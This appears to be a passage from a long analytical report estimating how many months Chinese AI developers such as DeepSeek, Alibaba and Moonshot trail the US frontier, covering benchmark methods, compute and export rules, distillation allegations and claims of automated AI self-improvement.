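To convert a date for the world's most capable models, such as OpenAI's March 2028 target, into a date for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, we need an estimate of how far those companies trail. Researchers usually express this as a capability lag, the time it takes a given group of models to match a frontier model's score. Estimates from 2026 range from about three to nine months, and much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers measured.

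### How to measure a lag

The simplest way to measure the lag is to take a new model's score and look up how much earlier another model first reached it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this for open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored 51. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that score 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time of GLM-5.2's release, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

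That figure is only right for launch day. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so GLM-5.2 would have been 5.4 months behind two months after launch if nothing had replaced it. The lag at launch is therefore shorter than the average lag over a year.

Press reports often give the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that Chinese models trailed by 6% in June, down from 9% in May, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October. Seven weeks later, the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best American one 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. That is a gap of 28%, and the jump from 3% probably reflects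 the choice of tests more than any change during those seven weeks. A percentage also can't be converted into months unless you know how fast scores on that test are rising.

### Overall ability: four months or eight?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. Epoch compared the models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it recalculated the index on many random resamples of the test results, and counted the open-weight model as having plausibly caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them.

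This rule favors the followers, because a model with few test results has a very uncertain score and so can appear to have caught up sooner than a thoroughly tested one. When Epoch required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the average lag rose to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored about 153. Under the stricter rule, K2.6 was at least five months behind at release.

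Epoch's figure also measures the lag of open-weight models rather than Chinese models. The two groups differ because OpenAI has published the weights of some models and Alibaba keeps some of its Qwen models closed. This hardly mattered in early 2026, because the leading open-weight models in Epoch's data were all Chinese (DeepSeek-V3.2, then Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6). It could matter more in future, since Alibaba has kept Qwen 4 closed and Tom's Hardware reports that Western companies are releasing better open-weight models.

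The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a lag twice as long for DeepSeek. CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro, which DeepSeek released in April 2026, on nine sets of tasks and put it about eight months behind the frontier. The method comes from educational testing and treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

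p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then reports ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

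On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were roughly two months old. But on CAISI's tests it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. Some individual results show where the difference comes from. The GLM-5.2 column is from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai is Zhipu's newer name.

| Test | Questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
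|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | Yes | 74% | 75% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 32% | 39% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44% | 42% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Partly | 46% | | 79% |

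The models are close on mathematics and science and far apart on the last three tests, none of which DeepSeek's report featured. Even if the Chinese models saw the public questions in training, that can't fully explain the pattern, because the hacking puzzles are public too and show one of the widest gaps. Contest mathematics is now nearly useless for measuring a lag, because all three models score close to full marks.

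CAISI weighted its five subject areas equally, so cyber tasks and abstract reasoning make up two fifths of the result. Someone who needs a model mainly for science questions would notice a lag much shorter than eight months. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, so it did not pick them to make DeepSeek look bad. But it is not a disinterested judge, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also sets the export rules on chips.

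Differences in method may explain most of the four-month gap between the two estimates. Epoch had no score for V4 Pro, and its stricter rule accounts for two of the months. Private tests may account for much of the rest. *How far behind are open models*, an article on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public and private tests and finds that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests can overstate the gap, because people who use them often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower the score. CAISI avoided this by running V4 Pro on servers it controlled and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published results.

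CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Six months is a reasonable central estimate of how far the best Chinese models are behind the frontier in mid-2026, but an individual company can be further behind.

### Cyber tasks

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute measured how far GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro trail the frontier at hacking. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and V4 Pro about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

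AISI also ran a much longer exercise called The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 computers. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. V4 Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier even when it was new. AISI considers these results weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such exercises. A model may also stall because it is bad at long projects in general, rather than at hacking.

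This gap of four to seven months is smaller than the six to ten months that AISI measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. It also says that its results don't support conclusions about other abilities. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 support that caution, since the model was four months behind on cyber tasks but six months behind overall.

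These comparisons give every model the same number of tokens, and the results might differ if every model had the same budget in dollars. A full run of the network exercise cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so a user could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra attempts would help with tasks where one success is enough, but not with a step that V4 Pro can never complete.

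Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but fell well short of the leaders. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested K3 ten times on the same network exercise. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the whole attack once. On 41 tasks about exploiting faults in Chrome, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so on 20 tasks on average. The two institutes call the results preliminary and did not convert them into a lag in months.

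Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives the most recent estimate, a cyber lag of six to seven months in October 2026, based on Zhipu's GLM-5.3. This is slightly longer than AISI's estimate, but Epoch and AISI used different tests, so the difference isn't enough to show that the lag has grown since July. Epoch measured only cyber ability, so Tom's Hardware's description of the result as a gap "in intelligence" is too broad.

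### DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi on one index

Comparisons between models have to use a single version of an index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index at launch and 47 by late November, probably because Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between. Comparing the 55 with another model's newer score would make Moonshot look eight points better than it should.

On the late-November version, K3.1 Pro was the top Chinese model, 18 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B scored 20, but it is a small model that people can run on their own machines, so its score isn't a fair measure of what Alibaba can build. Epoch AI's May 2026 index is older but puts larger models from all three companies on one scale.

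| Model | Released | Score | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 143–152 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max Preview (Alibaba) | April 2026 | 150.2 | 147–159 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | April 2026 | 151.6 | 148–159 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 2026 | 159.4 | 156–167 |

The ranges for Qwen and Kimi overlap almost completely, so they don't show that Moonshot was ahead of Alibaba. DeepSeek's score is lower mainly because its model is more than four months older.

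The order among Chinese developers also changes with almost every release. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model. V4 Pro replaced it in the spring of 2026, and then GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model from any country. Positions in the world ranking can change just as fast. Kimi K3 was third on the Artificial Analysis index in July and ninth by the middle of September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). K3 fell because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI all released better models in those two months.

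### How scores can mislead

Test questions and answers often end up on the internet and then in training data. A model can then reproduce an answer from that data instead of working it out. Even without a leak, developers can get a misleadingly high score by training a model heavily on problems of the same type as the test. Epoch AI thinks this is a plausible reason why open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests. Both problems make the lag look shorter than it is.

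Developers choose which test results to publish, so their own results need particular care. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but on PortBench, whose questions are private, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, while the older Opus 4.6 had scored 60%. Scores can also depend on the wording of the prompt. CAISI used Zhipu's prompt for the mathematics tests and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it.

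Another problem is that outsiders can only test models they have access to, and American developers don't always release their most capable ones, for safety or commercial reasons. Suppose American developers finish a model three months before releasing it, and Chinese developers finish theirs one month before. A four-month lag between release dates would then mean a lag of 4 + 3 − 1 = 6 months between completion dates. Nobody outside the companies knows how long they actually hold models, but if American companies hold theirs for longer, published lags are too short.

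### The distillation allegations

American companies and officials say that some Chinese developers have reduced their lag by distillation, training their models on the outputs of American ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in secret and against its terms of service, since it is ordinary for a company to distill its own models.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese company, of using about 24,000 fake accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. Anthropic attributed over 3.4 million of these to Moonshot, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to American lawmakers.

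Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, made the most specific claim on 22 July, six days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. He said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3, using an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. Moonshot did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the claim "entirely unfounded". Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese laboratories, which it doesn't name, deny that distillation explains their progress. In September the FBI and two other American agencies repeated the general accusation against Chinese developers.

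Kratsios did not publish his evidence, as researchers quickly pointed out (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The public evidence is weak. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. Distillation could cause this, but so could training on ordinary web pages, because the internet is now full of text written by Claude.

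Sceptics also doubted that Moonshot had had enough time to copy from Fable. ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) notes that Fable came out on 1 July, only 15 days before K3. But yaroslavvb's data from 17 June already include a score for Fable 5, and The Standard mentions that the American government had forced Anthropic to withdraw the model about a month before K3's launch. At least some people therefore had access to Fable in June, and 1 July was probably the date of its return. Even so, Moonshot must have done most of K3's training before then, so copying from Fable could have affected only the last stage.

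The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why K3 does so well on general tests and so much worse at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of advanced hacking. However, GLM-5.2 has the opposite pattern, with a shorter lag on cyber tasks than overall. Moonshot may simply have spent less effort on hacking than on programming.

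Predictions of the lag depend partly on whether the allegations are true. A company that learns from American models can follow them closely, but copying alone won't put it ahead, and it falls further behind if the Americans restrict access. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October. With Chinese companies also short of chips, Tom's Hardware estimates that the lag could grow to as much as nine months if these defences work. If the companies owe little to distillation, better defences should make little difference.

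### What Chinese researchers expected in January 2026

Several people who build these models are less confident than much of the press that Chinese companies will catch up. At the January 2026 panel that ChinaTalk translated, Lin Junyang (Justin Lin), then at Qwen, gave a Chinese company a less than 20% chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years (by January 2029 to January 2031). Tang Jie of Zhipu warned that the gap might be widening. Yao Shunyu of Tencent was more hopeful.

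Lin's forecast is the most useful because it gives both a probability and a period. It also went against the interest of his employer, Alibaba, which would have preferred a forecast that Qwen would soon win. But like any catch-up forecast, it gives no date for AGI, and Lin would be right even if Chinese developers stayed only four months behind for all five years.

The evidence on Tang's warning is mixed. Epoch put the average lag at three months between January 2023 and October 2025 and at four months in early 2026, a slight widening. AISI found that the cyber lag had narrowed over a similar period. The 18-point gap in late November also makes 2026, the early end of Liang's catch-up forecast, look too optimistic, but the forecast extends to May 2028.

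Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind, yet people still describe China as catching up. Part of the confusion is that Chinese models can improve very fast without getting any closer to the frontier. If frontier models improve at the same rate, each Chinese release is a big advance on the last one, but the lag stays the same.

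### From a lag to a date

If the frontier reaches some threshold in March 2028, OpenAI's target date, and Chinese models stay exactly four months behind, they will reach the same threshold in July 2028. This estimate depends on both the date and the lag being accurate, and OpenAI may miss its target.

The lag is also unlikely to stay constant. The table keeps the March 2028 date and changes only the assumption about the lag.

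| Assumed lag | When Chinese models reach the threshold |
|---|---|
| Always four months | July 2028 |
| Always eight months | November 2028 |
| Four months in May 2026, growing by one month every six months | December 2028 |
| Four months in May 2026, shrinking by one month every six months | About nine days after the frontier |

In the third row, the lag has grown to 7.7 months by March 2028. It keeps growing while the Chinese developers work towards the threshold, so they reach it 9.2 months later. A change in the lag too slow to notice from one quarter to the next can therefore move their arrival date by most of a year.

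The calculation also assumes that existing tests measure the threshold. The lag varies by ability. It is close to zero in contest mathematics, but Epoch found a lag of about seven months on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs. Nobody has measured a lag for continual learning, Liang's minimum standard for AGI, because no developer has a working method. If an American company discovers one, other developers might need only weeks to catch up if it publishes the method, but years if it keeps the method secret.

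The leaders can also use a new ability before they release it. If an American company keeps its automated researcher to itself for six months, until September 2028, a Chinese company that depends on studying released models can't start until then. With a four-month lag, it would match the American system in January 2029.

The leader could also pull away during those months. Suppose the automated researcher doubles the pace of American research from March 2028. By July, when the Chinese models reach the threshold, the Americans have made as much progress as they would have made in eight months at the old pace. If Chinese research continues at the old pace, the Chinese models reach the Americans' July level in March 2029, so the lag has doubled to eight months. If reaching the threshold doubles the pace of Chinese research as well, they reach that level in November 2028. The lag is then still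 four months, but each month now represents twice as much progress, so the gap in ability is twice as large.

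## Computing power and self-improvement: what the plans depend on

All three companies need chips, and the founder or chief executive of each has said they expect AI to help build better AI. The public evidence about chips is much better, because outsiders can estimate their number from customs records, company accounts and satellite images, while only the companies can see how their research is going.

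### How much compute China has

Researchers usually measure AI compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100, a chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Since then, about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

The gap looks wider when researchers compare who owns the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, while five American companies owned over 70%. The estimate excludes smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad.

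Smuggling could explain much of the difference between 5% and 10%. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. In the ownership data, Google has about five million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, so China's 5% is about one million. Adding the median smuggling estimate raises China's total to roughly 1.7 million, or 8%.

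Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about two million. OpenAI alone was using 1.7 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). One American company therefore had nearly as much compute as all of China, where many developers share it. Liang complained to investors that China has far too many companies building the same kind of model, while America has perhaps three, according to Momentum Works' transcript.

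At a Beijing summit in January 2026, executives described American infrastructure as 10 to 100 times larger than China's, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Epoch's figures allow a rough check of this estimate.

| What is compared | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI compute since 2022, by location | About 10% | 72% | 7 |
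| Share of AI compute owned, end of 2025 | Just over 5% | Over 70% (five companies) | About 14 |
| One large site each, autumn 2026 | 81,000 H100-equivalents (Huawei, Horinger) | About 1.2 million (SpaceX, Colossus 2) | 14 |
| Chip output in 2026 | 880,000 H100-equivalents (Huawei) | 23 million (Nvidia) | 26 |

The gap in computing power between the two countries is about tenfold, and a hundredfold is too high an estimate. A hundredfold could still be right for one Chinese research team, counting only the chips it has left after its company has served its customers.

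The last row matters most for the future because it shows what each side is adding. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing power of an H100, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to a chip's processor. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei probably does worse in practice than in these on-paper comparisons because its software is less mature.

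### What the export rules allow

Washington began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and relaxed the rules in January 2026. The Commerce Department, which had by default refused applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, began to consider them case by case. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), sellers had to submit the chips for independent testing in America, pay a 25% tariff and keep shipments to China below half of what they sold to American customers. By 11 May the department had approved 879,868 of these chips for companies with links to China, including 75,000 for Alibaba, according to a congressional report covered in Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026).

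An H200 does about as many calculations as an H100 but has more memory, so the approved chips would provide roughly as much compute as Huawei's entire output for 2026. Many of them never arrived. In November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China, where the government limits imports to encourage companies to buy domestic chips. Several of the largest internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia then stopped shipping these chips to China and gave no public reason. Beijing is therefore causing part of the shortage by choice, and could ease it quickly if Nvidia resumed deliveries.

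Chinese companies have also rented American chips in other countries, which was generally legal. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to close this route. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that gives companies based in China access to more than the equivalent of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get one. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China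 From Indirect Access* (2026) describes the rule as taking effect immediately, while Singh gives the effective date as 19 November.

If Chinese companies lost all of this rented capacity, China's total would fall by about a quarter on the institute's estimate. The leading developers could lose a larger share. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a post on X that DeepSeek and Moonshot built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American companies are not allowed to export to China. A post on X is weak evidence, but if he is right, both companies depend on American hardware more than the ownership figures suggest.

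### Chips from Alibaba and DeepSeek

Alibaba has its own chip designer, T-Head, whose newest product is the Zhenwu V900, a chip for both training and running models. Wu claims that it performs three times as well as the M890, which came out in May 2026. Alibaba (2026) had made the same claim for the M890 over its predecessor. Wu does not name the measure behind the V900 figure. The chip can calculate with four-bit numbers, and chips do more calculations per second with shorter numbers, so part of the gain may come from lower precision.

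Alibaba plans to start mass production of the V900 in the first quarter of 2027, about six months earlier than it planned in May. Its roadmap then put the V900 in the third quarter, according to China AI Dispatch's *The Stack Completes*.

Alibaba also says its new servers can link up to 500,000 V900 chips in one cluster, but it hasn't announced a cluster of that size. A full cluster would need almost as many chips as the 560,000 that T-Head had shipped in total by May. Memory could be an even bigger problem. Each V900 has 216 gigabytes, so a full cluster would need 108 million gigabytes. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese factories will supply Huawei with enough high-bandwidth memory in 2026 for 240,000 chips with 96 gigabytes each, or 23 million gigabytes. Alibaba would need nearly five times that amount from Chinese factories to fill one cluster, unless it uses a slower type of memory or has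 foreign supplies.

DeepSeek is at a much earlier stage. Reuters reported in July 2026 that it was developing a chip to reduce its reliance on Nvidia and Huawei (Semafor, *DeepSeek’s AI chip plans*, 2026). The project was about a year old, and DeepSeek was still talking to chip designers, factories and memory suppliers (Republic World, *China's DeepSeek's New Bid to Take On OpenAI Involves Custom AI Chips*). The chip is meant for running finished models, so at best it would free other chips for training. DeepSeek would also face the same shortages of advanced manufacturing and memory as everyone else.

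Chinese developers may not be able to train a leading model on domestic chips alone. Meituan, a food-delivery company, claims to have trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, though Tech Buzz China asks in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* whether this is technically plausible. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. They can still train on Chinese chips when they have to, but at a higher cost.

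### What 20 gigawatts would amount to

Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, had a capacity of about 946 megawatts in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Alibaba Cloud's 2032 target of 20 gigawatts is about 21 times as much, but that is a worldwide total, while Colossus 2 is a single site that is already running.

Comparing one company's total with another's is fairer. OpenAI used about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If it kept tripling every year, it would pass 20 gigawatts in early 2028, almost five years before the end of 2032. OpenAI may well be unable to sustain that growth, but it could grow much more slowly and still reach 20 gigawatts before Alibaba. Even this comparison favors Alibaba, because OpenAI's figure covers only AI, while Alibaba's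 includes the websites and databases that Alibaba Cloud runs for its customers.

The same amount of electricity can also power very different amounts of compute. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Inner Mongolia site gets 81,000 H100-equivalents from 170 megawatts, or about 480 per megawatt. OpenAI's fleet got about 920 per megawatt at the end of 2025. At those rates, 20 gigawatts would support 9.5 million to 18 million H100-equivalents, depending on whose chips Alibaba could get. Better chips should raise both figures by 2032.

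Twenty gigawatts may be much less impressive in 2032 than it sounds today, because the rest of the world is expanding too. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the total power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Two more years at that pace would make the quarterly total about six times as large as it is now.

### Can better methods make up for fewer chips?

The best evidence that Chinese developers use their chips well is how closely they follow the frontier. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025. If ability depended only on compute and the leaders' compute quadrupled every year, a developer with a seventh as much would be behind by

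log 7 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.4 years,

or 17 months. With a fourteenth as much, it would be 23 months behind. The measured lag is nearer six months. This calculation is crude, because a national total says little about the size of any one training run, and followers save effort by knowing what has already worked. Distillation may also account for some of the difference. But compute clearly isn't the only thing that matters.

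Small models provide more evidence. In August 2026 Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, with 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index. In *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, Willison (2026) was astonished that it scored just one point below a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.7 trillion parameters, about 63 times as many. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, scored only slightly higher, at 56.

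After Artificial Analysis later changed its tests, the small model scored 20 in late November, while Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* gives a score of 34 for an updated version of the flagship. The gap had grown from four points to 14, so the older tests probably made the small model look closer to the flagship than it was.

A model can also do better by using more compute when it runs. On a test of office tasks, Qwen3.8-Max took 64 steps per task where its predecessor took 14, and it read 15 times as many tokens, according to The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*. The updated version needs 43 minutes for an average task on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with a median of 12 minutes for similar models. Slow servers cause some of the delay, but the model also writes more than twice as many tokens as the median. A company short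 of chips can't easily provide that much compute to millions of customers.

Liang argues that scarcity has made Chinese companies efficient. He told investors that American companies don't have to keep costs down and so don't learn how to. He also said that time, rather than money or chips, limits DeepSeek's progress on high-quality training data, because Chinese companies had been working on it seriously for only about six months. He expected them to handle the problem fairly well within a year. If he's right, some of the gap in ability could close without more hardware.

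The weakness of the efficiency argument is that American companies can use the same methods, especially when Chinese developers publish their models. If a new technique doubles what everyone gets from a chip, a company with ten times the chips still has ten times the effective compute. Efficiency helps a follower catch up only if the leaders are slow to copy the methods or if extra compute matters less beyond some point.

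### Alibaba's month of automated training

The plans also depend on AI speeding up AI research. Alibaba has made the most specific Chinese claim about this. In September 2026, it announced that Qwen3.8-Max had completed 33 cycles of improvement in a month of fully automated runs. The model's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 40 to 45 after the update.

The model set up a training process, produced and checked training data, designed experiments and looked for the causes of errors. IT之家's *阿里 Qwen4 和下代视频模型训练中，Qwen4.5 后模型将扩展至 5-10T 参数* (2026), a Chinese report from the conference, puts the human contribution at "zero". According to Khaleej Times, Wu spoke more carefully of limited human involvement. Both may be right if people stayed out of the loop but did the work around it. Somebody at Alibaba presumably chose the starting model and the goal, provided the chips and decided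 the result was good enough to release.

Thirty-three cycles in a month is about one every 22 hours. That is too short to train a model with 2.4 trillion parameters from scratch, so the cycles were almost certainly rounds of further training or smaller experiments on an existing model. TechNode's *Alibaba upgrades Qwen3.8-Max with a new 0902 snapshot* (2026) supports this reading. It says an update released on 2 September, probably the model in question, had extra training for programming and office work.

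Alibaba described two other experiments in which the model worked on hardware. In one, it spent more than 60 hours redesigning part of a chip and reduced its area by 42%. In the other, it adapted the software that runs a smaller Qwen model to a T-Head chip that was new to it, and the chip then handled 96% more work. If Alibaba could repeat that result widely, self-improvement could ease the shortage of compute by nearly doubling the work those chips do for customers, but so far the result covers only one model on one chip.

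All of this evidence comes from Alibaba, and no outside group appears to have checked the process. Artificial Analysis tests finished models and doesn't see how companies train them, so its scores can't confirm that the 33 cycles took place or that they ran without help. It later gave the September version a score of 34, which doesn't contradict Alibaba's 45 because the tests had changed.

Readers may also confuse this run with a separate experiment that Alibaba described in August. The number 33 appears in both, which seems to be a coincidence. In the August account, the same model spent about 125 hours reproducing a research paper and ran 33 training jobs, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks* (2026). It tried 18 ideas of its own and beat the paper's method by 2.7 points on a mathematics test. That is a good sign that the model can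 do useful research on a narrow question.

### Why one rise does not show acceleration

Recursive self-improvement matters for timelines only if each improvement makes the next one faster or larger. Alibaba published one score from before the run and one from after it, and many different patterns of improvement could connect the two. The three patterns below are invented examples.

| Pattern | Start | After 11 cycles | After 22 | After 33 |
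|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains shrink by half every 11 cycles | 40 | 42.9 | 44.3 | 45 |
| Steady gains | 40 | 41.7 | 43.3 | 45 |
| Gains double every 11 cycles | 40 | 40.7 | 42.1 | 45 |

In the first row, the process has few improvements left to find, and another 33 cycles would add less than one point. In the last row, they would add 40 points if the pattern could continue that long. To tell these patterns apart, we would need Alibaba to publish the score after each cycle and the compute each cycle used.

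The cycles may not have caused the whole rise. IT之家 credits it to a combination of self-improvement, post-training and other techniques, and Moonshot's 11-point gain from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro suggests that ordinary post-training alone can produce a large improvement. To isolate the cycles' effect, Alibaba would need to have a human team work for a month with the same starting model and chips, then compare the results.

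It is also unclear which model did the research. If the original Qwen3.8-Max ran all 33 cycles, the model doing the research never improved, and the run was a long automated search. The process is recursive only if the improved model runs the next cycle. A simple test would be to give the old and new versions the same research problem and the same compute, and see whether the new one makes more progress.

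### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

The American companies have published more about how much of their research AI does, though these figures too are mostly self-reported. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic put Claude's share of the code merged into its software at over 80% in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it estimated, using ratings by its own models, that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February.

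OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still direct the work and set priorities. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

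Neither company has reported a sustained doubling of its research speed. That may seem odd next to a figure like 80%, but a share of the work is a poor guide to the pace of the whole. Suppose AI takes over a fraction p of a project and does that part s times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s).

If p is 26% and the AI does its part instantly, the project goes only 1.35 times as fast, because people still have to do the other 74% at the old speed. To double the pace, AI would have to take over at least half the work, measured by the time it used to take. Writing code is only part of research. If it takes half of a researcher's time and AI instantly does 80% of it, research goes at most 1.67 times as fast, and less if people have to check the code. The formula can underestimate the benefit when AI runs experiments that nobody would otherwise have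 had time for, but those experiments also need chips.

Anthropic and OpenAI describe how research is changing across a whole company, while Alibaba describes one successful run. A claim about a quarter of all research work is much broader than one about a month of automated training, and Anthropic can repeat its measurement to show a trend. However, a rising share wouldn't show that each new model makes the next one arrive sooner.

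### DeepSeek and Moonshot

DeepSeek and Moonshot don't appear to have published anything comparable. Liang's plan relies on models that help build their successors, but the leaked transcript contains no figures for how much time this saves.

Alibaba ran the nearest thing to a direct comparison in May 2026, when it asked several models to speed up a piece of software on its M890 chip without documentation. Its own Qwen3.7-Max worked for 35 hours and made the software ten times as fast, compared with 7.3 times for Zhipu's GLM 5.1, five times for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and 3.3 times for DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's latest AI model ran autonomously for 35 hours to optimize code*. The ranking deserves some suspicion because Alibaba ran the test on its own hardware and chose to publish it. Some models also stopped early, so the results partly reflect how long each model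 kept working. But even the lowest-scoring model more than tripled the software's speed, and AI laboratories pay engineers to do this kind of work, so DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models could probably speed up some of their makers' work.

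## Why a company may give no date

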